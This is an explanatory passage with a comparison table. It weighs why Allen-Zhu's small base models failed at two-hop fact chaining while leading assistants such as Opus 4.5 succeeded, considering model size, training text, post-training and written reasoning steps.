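Most of Allen-Zhu's base models guessed when given seven sentences about birth years. Opus 4.5 chained three facts from tables without writing out any steps, and the models tested on StateBench followed much longer series of changes. The two groups differ in at least four ways, and researchers have varied each of them to some extent.

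| Difference | Allen-Zhu's base models | Leading assistants | Closest test of that difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly undisclosed | Allen-Zhu's three sizes. Only the 8B Transformers beat chance, but they also had a different tokenizer |
| Training text | Web text with no added two-hop questions | Undisclosed | Yao and colleagues' small networks, which went from near chance to 100% with more examples |
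| Post-training | None | Extensive | Guo, Zhu and colleagues' 1,000 steps of two-hop training on Llama2-7B |
| Written steps | Not allowed | Usually allowed | Greenblatt's tests of Opus 4.5, below 31% without them on two hops and above 95% with them |

The evidence is cleanest for written steps, because Greenblatt compared the same model on the same questions with and without them. But written steps cannot explain the whole difference between the groups, because Opus 4.5 did not need them when the facts were in the prompt.

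The evidence on the other three is less direct. Yao and colleagues used small networks that chained memorised facts, and Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on general tasks might teach either more or less of this skill. Size, data and post-training all change together in leading assistants, so Opus 4.5's success shows that some combination of them is enough, but not which matters most.
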